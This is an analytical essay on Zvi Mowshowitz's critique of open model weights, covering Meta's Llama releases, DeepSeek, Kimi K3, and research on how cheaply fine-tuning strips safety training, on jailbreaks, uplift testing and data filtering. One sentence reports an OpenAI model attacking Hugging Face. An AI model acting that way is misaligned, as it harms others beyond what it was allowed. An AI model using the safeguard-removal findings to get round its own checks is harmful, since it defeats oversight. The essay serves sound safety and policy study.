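# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of open model weights and of Meta's Llama releases

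## What open weights are, and how Mowshowitz judged each release

Zvi Mowshowitz writes about artificial intelligence in *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a Substack newsletter that also runs on the forum LessWrong. Much of it is a numbered weekly round-up (number 27 came out in August 2023, number 179 in summer 2026) in which Mowshowitz quotes researchers, company staff and critics at length and argues with them. Big model releases get their own posts. A recurring subject is the publication of model weights, above all by Meta, the owner of Facebook, in its Llama series. Mowshowitz thinks this practice will become dangerous as models improve, but has found most actual releases acceptable when they happened. These views are consistent because judging a model is separate from judging the policy of the company that released it.

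### Weights and licences

A language model is essentially a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. For a large model, the file runs to hundreds of gigabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, has 405 billion weights. Most of the cost of a model comes from its main training, in which the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts the next fragment of text, or token, well across an enormous collection of documents (about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1). The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests. Later training on far smaller sets of examples adds these abilities, and the part that trains the model to refuse harmful requests is called safety training.

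Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. Some people use it to make a model write in their company's style, and others to stop it from refusing requests. Users of a closed model can reach the weights only through the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor them and cut them off. Meta published Llama 3.1 both as a base model and in an "Instruct" version that follows instructions. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (July 2024), Mowshowitz welcomed the base model because he thought safety training would not last on an open release anyway.

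Meta's label for Llama, "open source", fits badly. When Llama 2 came out in July 2023, its licence shut out companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Daring Fireball's *Facebook Releases Llama 2* (2023) relayed a list of those companies: Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Telegram (800 million users) and Snap (750 million). Twitter could use the model for free. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) pointed out that the Llama licence does not meet the Open Source Definition, which programmers usually use to judge such claims. He also passed on a theory that Meta insists on the term because the European Union's AI Act has special rules for open-source models and does not require them to meet that definition. Meta also keeps many details of its training methods secret. Mowshowitz, who thinks this secrecy is wise, calls Meta "an open weights AI company".

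Mowshowitz objects mainly to whom the licence restricts, rather than to terminology. Llama 4's terms again excluded large companies, required users to display the name "Llama" prominently, and gave European companies no licence. In *Llama Does Not Look Good 4 Anything* (2025), Mowshowitz advised Meta, "Be open, or be closed," and argued that the restrictions handicap the wrong side, because American companies have to obey them while foreign firms and governments, particularly China's, can ignore them.

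### A limit, not a ban

Mowshowitz stops short of demanding prohibition under the recurring heading "Open Weights Frontier Models Are Unsafe And Nothing Can Fix This". In *AI #179 Part 2*, published in summer 2026, Mowshowitz wrote that people may decide releasing such models is worth doing even though it is unsafe, and that one can favour open models up to some threshold while taking seriously the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of mental work. Mowshowitz does rule out publishing the AGI itself.

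That threshold can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is a fixed capability, such as planning and carrying out a cyberattack without human help, beyond which nobody should publish weights. A relative threshold is a distance behind the best closed models. Under a relative threshold, publishing the same weights could be reckless in the month a capability first appears but tolerable a year later, after defenders have practised with the closed version. Mowshowitz accepts that reasonable people will differ on where to set either threshold. "Everything is price", they wrote in April 2024, adding that a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 (a "4-level" model, in their shorthand) would never be fully safe to release, just as driving is never fully safe.

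This position is far from a ban. In *AI #27* (2023), Mowshowitz proposed a hypothetical worldwide deal, assumed to be enforceable, in which GPT-4, then the strongest model available, would become open and nothing more powerful ever would. Mowshowitz would "happily take that deal". They expected an open GPT-4 to cause plenty of petty harm and some frightening demonstrations, but almost certainly not to end the world, and they disagreed with acquaintances who wanted the existing GPT-4 destroyed. They opposed opening it without such a deal for a political reason, which was that each release builds support for the next, and they thought serious trouble could plausibly begin at the level of a future GPT-5. They considered it less likely than not that a model of that level, once loose, would do humanity irrecoverable harm, but they still found the risk too high for comfort.

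Three years later Mowshowitz conceded that the dangerous level "has proven higher than I expected", and added that the point stands. Logically it does, since a limit can exist and be higher than expected. But the concession matters more than its brevity suggests, because in practice the whole position depends on where the limit is. If the threshold can move, no number of harmless releases can disprove the warning. For much of this period Mowshowitz also marked the threshold by product generations (GPT-5, Llama 4), which companies name as they please.

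### Llama 1 and Llama 2

Meta meant to limit the first Llama to researchers, and in early 2023 it sent download links to those who applied. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights as a torrent on the message board 4chan. Mowshowitz argues that the leak was the "100% inevitable result" of how Meta had chosen to distribute the model, because if you send a large file to a crowd of people, one of them will share it. He therefore disagrees with people, including some sympathetic to the company, who call the leak an accident when they tell the story of Meta's open strategy.

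Mowshowitz's complaint is about how Llama 1 was released, and they were still drawing a practical lesson from it in 2026. That year they backed a proposal to let outside researchers examine the inner workings of powerful models without putting the weights online. They acknowledged that this still carries some risk of a leak, but said it can be a better tradeoff than publishing the weights, provided nobody repeats the Llama 1 procedure and assumes that the links will stay private.

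Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use on 18 July 2023. According to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, it immediately replaced Falcon-40B as the leading open model. In *Llama We Doing This Again* (2023), a first reaction to the release, Mowshowitz found the model, if anything, "too safe". By Meta's own measure, it produced rule-breaking answers about 4 per cent of the time, against about 7 per cent for ChatGPT. Mowshowitz reasoned that either Meta had become much better than OpenAI at making models resist trick prompts or it had made Llama 2 extremely cautious, and clearly favoured the second explanation.

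By the end of August their fuller verdict was that the model was unimpressive overall and especially bad at writing code. Some of the weakness was deliberate, since Meta had held back a stronger coding variant, Unnatural Code Llama. Holding it back made little difference, because within days outside developers had trained WizardCoder 34B on top of the version Meta did publish. WizardCoder solved 73.2 per cent of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, about the same as GPT-3.5, though Mowshowitz expected it to do worse than GPT-3.5 in real use. Other developers had already removed the model's refusals to answer certain requests.

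None of this alarmed Mowshowitz much, because the underlying model was weak. The same round-up carried a second-hand report that staff at a Meta social event had said the company had the computing power for Llama 3 and Llama 4, meant Llama 3 to match GPT-4, and would still publish it. The person who passed this on later withdrew the quotation's flippant tone but stood by its content. That plan did bother Mowshowitz. In April 2024, they recalled having said at the time of Llama 2 that the release to worry about was Llama 4.

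### Llama 3 and Llama 3.1

Meta released the first two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on 18 April 2024. Mowshowitz thought the release added practically no risk to human survival, called it a normal business decision, and cared about it only for what it implied about later releases. Mowshowitz wrote that Llama 4 would probably be fine, but said they were not confident of this.

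Meta's policy also seemed tolerable to Mowshowitz at this point. On the same day, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave a long interview to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. After it, Mowshowitz thought Zuckerberg's commitment to openness was strong but had limits, though Patel could not get Zuckerberg to say what they were. Mowshowitz suspected that he and Zuckerberg might not disagree much about which capabilities should stay closed, and thought this was all the more reason for Zuckerberg to name them.

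Meta released the 405-billion-parameter model three months later. Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama* described it as the largest open-source language model yet and roughly on par with the systems of OpenAI and Google. Mowshowitz rated it slightly lower, as the best open model but behind OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and saw little reason for someone who only wanted a chatbot to choose it. Mowshowitz expected people to use it mainly to build other models, through fine-tuning, synthetic training data and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Mowshowitz also expected it to help spammers and phishers, though most would not bother to pay to run such a large model.

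Mowshowitz was more than 99 per cent confident that the model was safe enough, and wrote, "I am fine with this release." Setting aside national security, he judged the release a net good for the world. He expected its largest effect to be the help it gave America's rivals, though he did not think that effect was large enough yet to be a crisis.

Mowshowitz's confidence came from experience with other 4-level models, such as GPT-4, which had by then been in public use for sixteen months. It did not come from Meta's safety tests, which Mowshowitz thought would have missed a danger had there been one. This inference has a gap, since people had used GPT-4 through a service that OpenAI monitored, with its refusals more or less in place, and Llama 3.1 would soon circulate without monitoring or refusals. Mowshowitz simply asserted that 4-level models are "essentially safe no matter what", because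 they have no dangerous abilities to unlock. Mowshowitz also quoted Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a group that had studied how cheaply one can remove Llama's safety training. Ladish's remark lends the claim some support: most of the real attacks Ladish had seen used GPT-4 itself, so attackers were already getting a good part of what a model of that class could give them. But Ladish also thought that the 405B model might be the first open one that attackers would prefer to a closed service.

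Mowshowitz was "dismayed" by the policy. Zuckerberg had published a letter with the release that presented openness as right for AI generally, and he didn't mention any point at which Meta would stop, either there or in a friendly interview. He had sounded more cautious in April. Mowshowitz would have called the release a net good overall if Zuckerberg had set any limit, even a distant one. Instead, he saw no strong connection between the evidence that this model was safe and Meta's decision to release it. Meta seemed set to keep releasing models until someone stopped it, and Mowshowitz expected that one day a model would be dangerous and the tests would quite likely miss it. He did allow for a kinder reading, in which an executive who has just given away a very expensive product has every incentive to sound like a believer, and might change his position once Meta had something it preferred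 to keep.

### Llama 4, and Meta since

Meta released Llama 4, which Mowshowitz had flagged in advance, on Saturday, 5 April 2025. Interconnects' *Llama 4* called a Saturday "utterly bizarre" for a major launch. Meta published two models, Scout and Maverick, and announced a much larger third, Behemoth. Mowshowitz called the two "deeply disappointing" and said he had never seen such a negative reaction to a model. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles, Maverick scored 4.38 per cent and Scout 0.5 per cent. Maverick's best result was second place on Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of anonymous answers, but the version that earned it was not the one Meta had published. Mowshowitz added Meta to the group of companies whose statements about their own models he thought nobody should trust.

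Misuse took up only a few lines of the post. Mowshowitz assumed that a licence forbidding abuse would stop no one, and that the main protection, at least until Behemoth appeared, was the models' inability to cause any new kind of trouble. Llama 4 was the generation he had feared in 2023, but its release is little evidence about his argument, because he had feared a level of capability that Llama 4 came nowhere near. The published Llama 4 models were a step down in training compute. Maverick has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them for any one token, and Meta trained it on about 22 trillion tokens. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post applied the usual rule of thumb, six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and got about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Llama 3.1 405B had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵, about seventeen times as many.

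Meta never released Behemoth, which Glenn Lockwood's reference notes, *Llama 4*, say was cancelled for poor performance. By April 2026, according to Codersera's *Why Llama 4 Is a Disaster* (2025), Meta had turned to new projects named Mango and Avocado inside its Superintelligence Labs. In summer 2026 Zuckerberg argued for openness again, this time in the Wall Street Journal. Meta held Behemoth back because it was weak, so its decision doesn't show what the company would do with a strong model that frightened its own testers.

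### DeepSeek and Kimi

Mowshowitz's post on Llama 4 described Meta as trying and failing to copy DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek had published the weights of its model V3 in December 2024 and those of R1, which reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. R1's release set off a fall in technology shares and led many commentators to say that China had caught up. Mowshowitz thought the model was impressive but the panic was silly, and listed the causes of the panic in June 2025, reprinting the list a year later in *On Kimi K3* (2026). Commentators had wrongly compared the computing cost of one V3 training run, about six million dollars, with the entire budgets of American companies. DeepSeek's free app also showed users the model's reasoning, which most of them had never seen a model do. And R1 came out just before a batch of American releases that made the remaining gap clear.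 Mowshowitz put DeepSeek roughly eight months behind at the time.

In that account, Mowshowitz describes R1 as a solid model from a company following close behind the leaders, and he does not suggest that the weights themselves were dangerous. He is more critical of how DeepSeek works. He says the company released each model irrevocably as soon as it could, with almost no thought for safety testing, and that this haste partly explains why it looked closer to the front than it was. DeepSeek also says it aims to publish AGI itself, a position he thinks nobody who is "a fan of humanity" can hold.

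Kimi K3 was a harder case. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced it on 16 July 2026, as Willison reported in *Kimi K3, and what we can still learn from the pelican benchmark* (2026). The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. Writing on 20 July, Mowshowitz expected it to become the strongest open model, perhaps six months behind the best closed ones. On one private test of hacking skill it did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though another tester found it oddly weak at security work. Moonshot said almost nothing about risks in its announcement, and users who looked for biology safeguards reported finding none.

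This time Mowshowitz did not call the release safe. They thought the most likely outcome was a modest rise in ordinary trouble, not enough to make anyone wish in hindsight that the release had been stopped. But they put the chance that the world would regret allowing it at about 10 per cent, and the chance that it would prove a rather serious mistake at about 2 per cent. Two years earlier they had been more than 99 per cent sure that releasing Llama 3.1 was safe. The two questions are not quite the same, and all these figures are personal estimates not based on a quantitative model, but Mowshowitz had clearly become less confident that such releases were safe.

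Mowshowitz was gentler about the policy behind Kimi K3 than about Zuckerberg's, calling Beijing's support for open models a highly reasonable strategy for a country that is behind and gains from having others adopt its technology. The reason seems to be that Mowshowitz believes the Chinese government already controls its developers more tightly than Western defenders of openness realise, and will end the releases abruptly once it has to. This reading of Beijing's intentions might be wrong, but if it is right, China has the limit that Mowshowitz asked Zuckerberg for in 2024.

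By the time of Kimi K3, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April 2026, also gave Mowshowitz a better marker for the threshold than a version number. Mowshowitz put Mythos in a separate category because it could link the steps of a cyberattack and carry them out by itself, at scale, which Kimi K3 could not do. Publishing the weights of a model with that ability would be a different matter, and in July Mowshowitz expected open models to reach that level within a few months. *AI #179 Part 2* gave a looser estimate, probably within a year. Mowshowitz saw three possible responses: defenders could repair enough of the world's software in time, everyone could put up with the damage, or someone could find a way to make an open model safe despite its capabilities. They expected some mixture of the first two and considered the third impossible.

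## Can the safety of an open model be made to last?

Mowshowitz's recurring heading, that open weights are unsafe and nothing can fix this, compresses a short argument:

1. Anyone who holds a model's weights can train it further.
2. A small amount of further training strips out its refusals, at very little cost.
3. Filters that sit outside the model, checking what goes in and what comes out, restrain only the people who choose to run them.
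4. So an open model is as unsafe as its most dangerous underlying capability, whatever its developer taught it to refuse.

The first step is true by definition. The second is a factual claim about cost. The third is nearly true by definition, since a filter is a separate program that someone running the model on their own machines can leave out. The word "nothing" also depends on the assumption that a developer cannot build a highly capable model that lacks the dangerous capability from the start, which Mowshowitz seldom argues for. The most interesting evidence since 2025 bears on that assumption.

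### Who the safeguards are for

When Meta released the first Llama 3 models in April 2024, Mowshowitz concluded from the accompanying documents that Meta was treating safety as a property of each deployment rather than of the model, so that whether Llama is safe depends on who is running it and what they want. Meta's later papers fit this reading. With Llama 3.1 it published Llama Guard 3, a small model that screens requests and answers. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the series, Llama Guard cut rule-breaking answers by 65 per cent on average but also led to more refusals of harmless requests. Meta's advice on preventing misuse is mostly for cloud companies that host the model, because they can monitor their customers and switch the filter on.

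Llama's safety is easier to maintain on Facebook and Instagram, where Meta wants the model to behave well and controls the whole system. Mowshowitz assumed Meta had probably done an adequate job there.

Users of a safeguarded service may try to talk the model out of its rules. Pliny the Prompter, a well-known jailbreaker, did this to Llama 3.1 on release day and called it "a piece of cake". Mowshowitz does not blame Meta in particular, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic can't stop it either, and whoever runs the service can at least see the abuse and close the account.

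That leaves people who download the weights and remove the refusals, or who download a copy that someone else has already altered. Mowshowitz assumed that Meta had no plan for them except to hope that the model's full abilities were not very dangerous. Many of these users are harmless. The first concrete project for Llama 3.1 405B that Mowshowitz came across was an attempt to recreate "Sydney", the erratic personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. But some people use altered models to do harm. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point to thousands of text models that people have retrained specifically to disable safeguards. They also say that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

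The safety of a closed model also depends on its deployment. But its developer decides how everyone can use it, so in practice the safety of the model and the safety of the deployment are nearly the same. Once the developer publishes the weights, it no longer controls how people use the model, and the two can differ.

### The price of removing refusals

The day after Llama 3.1 came out, Jeffrey Ladish wrote that Palisade Research could strip the safety training from Llama 3 70B in minutes for $0.50. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024), Palisade's paper on the work, reported 45 minutes and under $2.50 for the 70B model using standard methods, and under $0.50 for the 8B model. Newer methods were three to five times faster. Both costs reported for the 70B model are so low that the difference hardly matters.

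The altered models refused far fewer harmful requests and did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Volkov measured whether a model attempted an answer, not whether the answer was any good, so the result shows that refusals are easy to remove but not how much harm follows. Users don't each have to remove the refusals themselves, because someone else can publish an altered model. It took 20 days for somebody to publish a good unrestricted version of Llama 3 70B.

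Ordinary safety training is probably easy to remove because it leaves most of what a model knows in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and others, who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

Since then, researchers have tried to design safety training that survives tampering. The developers of these methods often report that they withstand retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack the best methods, they hold for only several hundred steps, where each step is one small adjustment of the weights. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining undoes any safeguard, and that the realistic aim is to make the process burdensome. Step 2 of Mowshowitz's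 argument has therefore held up through two more years of research into lasting safeguards.

Running a large model costs far more than removing its safeguards. Meta needed sixteen Nvidia H100 chips across two machines to run Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision. The expense keeps some casual troublemakers from using the biggest models, but also students and small companies.

### Which model did Meta test?

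If removing refusals is this easy, a developer who wants to know what a release will do has to test the version people will end up with. Mowshowitz made this point about Meta's finding that Llama 3.1 gave "insignificant uplift" to would-be attackers. Mowshowitz would give such a result only partial weight, and only if the testers had a deliberately unsafe version of the model. Ideally the testers would also fine-tune it and give it scaffolding, software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in stages. A model that refuses to help will show no uplift even if it could have helped.

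Meta ran two uplift studies. In the first, 62 of its employees, half of them security specialists, spent an hour on a simulated break-in with internet access but no model, then an hour on a different one with both internet access and Llama 3.1 405B. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), Meta's companion paper on security, reports that novices completed 22 per cent more stages with the model and took about nine minutes less per stage. Experts completed 6 per cent fewer stages. Neither difference was statistically significant.

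In the second study, on chemical and biological weapons, pairs of people with no or moderate formal training had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and found no significant advantage for the pairs with Llama 3.

Meta understood the problem that Mowshowitz raised. For a separate test of phishing, Wan and colleagues used a "helpful-only" version of Llama 3, so that safety tuning would not hide what the model could do. But in its accounts of the two uplift studies, Meta does not specify which version the participants had. The hacking results appear under a heading about risk "without guardrail mitigations", but the guardrails in that paper are external filters such as Llama Guard, so the heading doesn't show whether the model itself would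 still refuse. Mowshowitz's objection may or may not apply to these studies.

The objection is partly mistaken about tools. In the weapons study, Llama 3 could search the web, consult a library of hundreds of scientific papers and run code. The objection applies much better to another of Meta's tests, which examined whether Llama could carry out a ransomware attack by itself. Meta used neither fine-tuning nor extra tools in that test, and Wan and colleagues accept that an attacker who invested in them might do better.

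I would put more weight on a statistical weakness than on the question of refusals.

The volunteers complained about the quality of the model's help, such as its failure to pick out specific exploits, which suggests that refusals were not the main obstacle. But success rates varied so much among volunteers that the hacking study could detect only large effects. A 22 per cent gain for novices could be noise or a real and worrying improvement. Everyone also did the unaided stage first, so practice may have inflated the model's apparent benefit, while time pressure in the second stage may have reduced it.

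Joshua Saxe, who worked on the security paper at Meta, replied to Ladish's post about the $0.50 figure. Saxe respected the concern and answered that Meta had shown its work by publishing its automated tests, a white paper and three new guardrails alongside the model. This is a good answer to a charge of secrecy. Anyone can now run those tests on any version of Llama, including one that never refuses. But outsiders can run them only after the release, when the results can no longer change Meta's decision. The guardrails are also open to the objection in step 3 of Mowshowitz's argument.

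Mowshowitz's standard is demanding but feasible. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it adversarially to see how dangerous someone else could make it. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open model whose developer had reported doing this.

### Capabilities a model never learned

The best reply to Mowshowitz is to accept step 4 and build on it. If a model is as unsafe as its most dangerous capability, the developer can keep the model from learning that capability, so that nobody can unlock it later.

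O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford tested this on biology. They filtered the training text for material related to biological threats, then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. A list of keywords flagged between 8 and 10 per cent of documents. The strictest filter dropped them all, while a gentler one used a small classifier to let harmless documents back in during the final phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training.

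The team then tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but close to dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the full test, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the team used subsets that are harder to game. The filtered models did no better than chance on the most demanding subset, and their general knowledge did not decline.

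The filtered models also resisted attacks that retrained them for up to 10,000 steps on some 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, over ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text was enough to break the rival safeguard that the team tried, but the filtered models still lacked the biothreat knowledge afterwards.

These results weaken the step from "refusals can be removed cheaply" to "nothing can fix this". Removing a refusal exposes knowledge the model already has, whereas restoring missing knowledge requires good data. The WMDP datasets cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The results don't affect steps 1 and 3, and they don't make refusals any harder to remove.

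The approach has serious limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues set out themselves. Ten thousand steps of retraining is not much in absolute terms, and an attacker who can manage a hundred can almost certainly manage more. The filtered models also answered well when given a scientific abstract containing the answer. Adding the rival safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied documents together. The team points out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. That seems less reassuring for a strong model, which may understand a difficult paper much better than its user.

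The models were also small, and weaker than other open models of their size. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from harmless material, and nobody yet knows how many. Results elsewhere are mixed. Casper and colleagues, whose two lead authors also led *Deep Ignorance*, cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. They add that developers rarely publish enough detail to explain such differences.

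Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open models, describes the removal of specialised dangerous knowledge as an active research question rather than an established solution in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026). The company proposes to release models in stages, through monitored access, hosted fine-tuning and early access for vetted defenders, and to widen access only when the evidence supports it. Before publishing its Inkling models, it commissioned tests from four outside organisations and ran a fine-tuning study to bring out their worst-case capabilities, which is close to what Mowshowitz had asked of Meta. It concluded that Inkling added no material risk beyond that of existing open models. The proposal gives a developer good reasons to stop before the last stage but no way to keep a dangerous model safe once the weights are out, so it is compatible with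 Mowshowitz's argument.

In October, Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a frontier-scale model whose hacking skills it said it had deliberately reduced. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) described growing fear of AI-powered hacking at the time. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that removing cyberattack material from the training data lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 per cent to 81 per cent. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent.

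The cut makes the model fail about twice as many of the tasks as it otherwise would. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since July, and K3.1 Pro is still far better at hacking than the model whose release Mowshowitz thought the world had a 10 per cent chance of regretting.

The reduction may not last, either. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot built the model on the same base as K3 and changed mainly the later training. The *Deep Ignorance* models resisted tampering because the knowledge was missing from their main training, so their success is no reason to expect K3.1 Pro to resist it too. But the lost skill may have taken more computing power to teach than most attackers have, which would make it hard to restore.

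Hacking is hard to filter out. Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, as in virology. Hacking skills overlap heavily with those needed for programming and for defending systems, and few people would want a model whose developer had filtered out all of them. Filtering also seems to do little about tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests, which O'Brien and colleagues suspect a model can pick up without learning any particular fact. These limits matter because Mowshowitz uses autonomous hacking as the marker for the danger threshold, and worries more about very capable systems that people let act without restraints. Filtering has so far protected best against a different danger, a novice looking for specialised biological knowledge.

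## Irreversible release, marginal risk and the NTIA report

Filtering the training data and testing the worst-case version both make a developer less likely to publish something dangerous by mistake, but neither rules it out. A lot therefore depends on what the developer can do afterwards, which is a great deal if the model is closed. In summer 2026 an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a site where people publish open models. Mowshowitz relayed a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told journalists the model was permanently deactivated. OpenAI could not have done that if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights.

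### Mistakes nobody can take back

Supporters of openness accept this. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), a team that included researchers from Meta and Hugging Face, list the inability to withdraw a released model among five distinctive properties of open models. The other four are wider access, easier modification, the ability to run the model on one's own machines, and the developer's inability to see how people use it. They note that a developer can ask sites to stop distributing a model, but people who already have copies can keep and share them. This permanence partly benefits science, because companies regularly retire closed models and nobody can then repeat experiments that used them.

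Irreversibility makes a mistaken release more damaging, though it doesn't make a release harmful in itself. The total damage from a dangerous model is roughly its monthly damage multiplied by the number of months the damage continues. The developer of a closed model can end the damage once it notices, whereas damage from an open model continues until defenders close the gap that attackers are using. The weights stay available permanently, but the danger may not last. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as people repair those flaws. A closed model can also become impossible to recall if someone steals a copy of its weights.

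A developer may also be slow to learn that it has made a mistake. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superhuman AI, argued in its *Response to NTIA AI Open Model Weights RFC* (2024) that no reliable method exists for predicting a model's capabilities before training, or for ruling out unexpected ones afterwards. MIRI nevertheless thought that the systems of early 2024 were probably too limited to cause a catastrophe.

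In 2026, US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to shut a model down, or cut customers off, in a crisis. Mowshowitz supported it and pointed out that an open model cannot have such a switch. The bill covers only models that a company hosts, so it would do nothing about a dangerous model whose weights were already public.

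### Withholding models or defending against them

In April 2024 Mowshowitz compared the choice of how to handle the release of capable AI models to the choice a government faces when a pandemic approaches. The government can let the virus spread, suppress it early, or do something in between and manage the consequences. With Covid-19, people found the first two options unacceptable and chose the third, which "did not go great". For AI, the first option is to publish everything and hope that competition produces a good result, the second is to prevent the release of sufficiently capable models, and the third is to release them and control what people do with them.

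The researcher Andrew Critch had proposed, in effect, making civilisation robust against whatever the released models can do, starting with the large computing centres that a rogue AI or its backers might use. Mowshowitz replied that this was "strictly harder" than withholding the models, because a government would still need the same controls over computing and would also have to watch everyone who might be running a model. He guessed that this could mean monitoring personal computers or even phones. People who favour openness because they distrust central control would then be subject to more central control.

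The argument is strong where few organisations can train a model and many can run it. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so the number of people to watch rises sharply once it is released. But "strictly harder" is true only if the authorities can reach every developer capable of training such a model. If one is in a country that refuses to cooperate, withholding fails and the defences are needed anyway. Mowshowitz's view of how practical suppression would be was also partly conditional, as he called it very practical if Zuckerberg was right that energy would soon limit AI's growth. The comparison with a virus is limited, because a virus copies itself using its victims, while each working copy of a large model needs expensive hardware.

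Mowshowitz made the same point in 2026 about the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year to set safety rules for the largest developers. Critics objected that a future regulator might tighten the bill's thresholds to cover open models. Mowshowitz replied that no bill can both deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks and let anyone publish any open model regardless of what the government decides about the situation, so legislators could "pick at most one".

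This is right as a claim about guarantees, because a law that may never stop a release can't guarantee against the harm a release makes possible. A law can still make that harm less likely in other ways, such as requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check who their customers are, a measure Mowshowitz has backed. The disagreement is over how much such defences can do. Mowshowitz thinks they work only up to some level of capability, because defenders prepare for the few attacks they can imagine.

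### What a release adds

Irreversibility shows that errors are costly, but not which releases are errors. Kapoor and colleagues designed their framework for that question. It measures marginal risk: how much an open release adds to the danger of deliberate misuse, beyond what closed models and older technology such as web search already allow. They borrowed the approach from computer security, and Kapoor and colleagues divide it into six steps:

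1. Name the threat and who poses it. A lone amateur and a state laboratory need different analyses, even if they want the same pathogen.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. List the existing defences. Against phishing, for example, email providers scan messages and network traffic, and operating systems warn users about malicious downloads.
4. Estimate what open release adds, both to existing technology and to closed models.
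5. Ask how hard it would be to build new defences, or strengthen old ones, against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, so that others can see where they disagree.

Their cautionary example is an October 2023 study by Gopal and colleagues from MIT, which examined what a malicious user of Llama 2 might learn about making a virus capable of causing a pandemic. The findings were ominous, and the team concluded that the world should avoid spreading model weights because nobody can stop others from removing the safeguards.

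The study did not address step 2, because it did not compare what people learned from the model with what they could have found on the web. It therefore could not show that the model made anyone more dangerous. OpenAI and the research organisation RAND later each made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

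This is a serious defect in the study, though the later results don't show that the risk was zero. A real difference can be too small for a study to detect, as with Meta's hacking trial. The follow-ups also tested the models available at the time. Gopal's team later acknowledged it had not distinguished clearly enough between current and future models, and said its argument was mainly about future ones. It proposed insurance against catastrophes, which would cost a developer far less if good tests showed the model to be safe. This position is more defensible, but an experiment on Llama 2 can do little to support it.

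Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low at the time, partly because defenders can use AI too. But they found the marginal risk considerable for sexual images made of people without their consent, and thought good defences were hard to imagine. Across seven kinds of misuse, they found that most earlier studies had not measured marginal risk clearly. They also warned that low marginal risk today does not mean the risk will stay low.

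An argument Mowshowitz made in April 2024 bears on this method, though it was a reply to other people. Mowshowitz objected to the claim that if open models make a problem worse but restricting them would not solve it, the problem is no reason to restrict them. Mowshowitz argued that unless someone has another solution and will actually carry it out, the remaining danger usually makes it more important to remove one of its causes.

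That slightly overstates the case. Suppose two independent causes each carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster. Together they carry a 19 per cent chance, so removing one lowers the risk by nine percentage points. If that cause were the only one, removing it would lower the risk by ten. The second cause therefore makes removing the first slightly less valuable, not more. But nine points is still nearly the whole benefit, so Mowshowitz is right that the reasoning fails. The reasoning holds only where one cause fully replaces another, as when the web already gives an attacker everything the model would. Step 2 is meant to check whether that is the case.

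Mowshowitz argues more specifically that many harmful acts are already possible for anyone who reads enough, and that most people never commit them, partly because the idea doesn't occur to them and working out the details is tedious. He argues that a capable assistant lowers both barriers. This claim is harder to test because trials like Meta's give volunteers a harmful goal and time to pursue it, so they can't measure how many people would have started on their own.

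### One risk, several developers

The answer to step 4 depends on what the analyst compares the release with. Three months before Llama 3 400B came out, for example, Mowshowitz estimated the chance that releasing it would be directly safe. The estimate was between 99 and 99.9 per cent compared with a world in which nobody ever published a 4-level model, and above 99.9 per cent compared with one in which other developers published similar models anyway. Neither figure includes indirect dangers.

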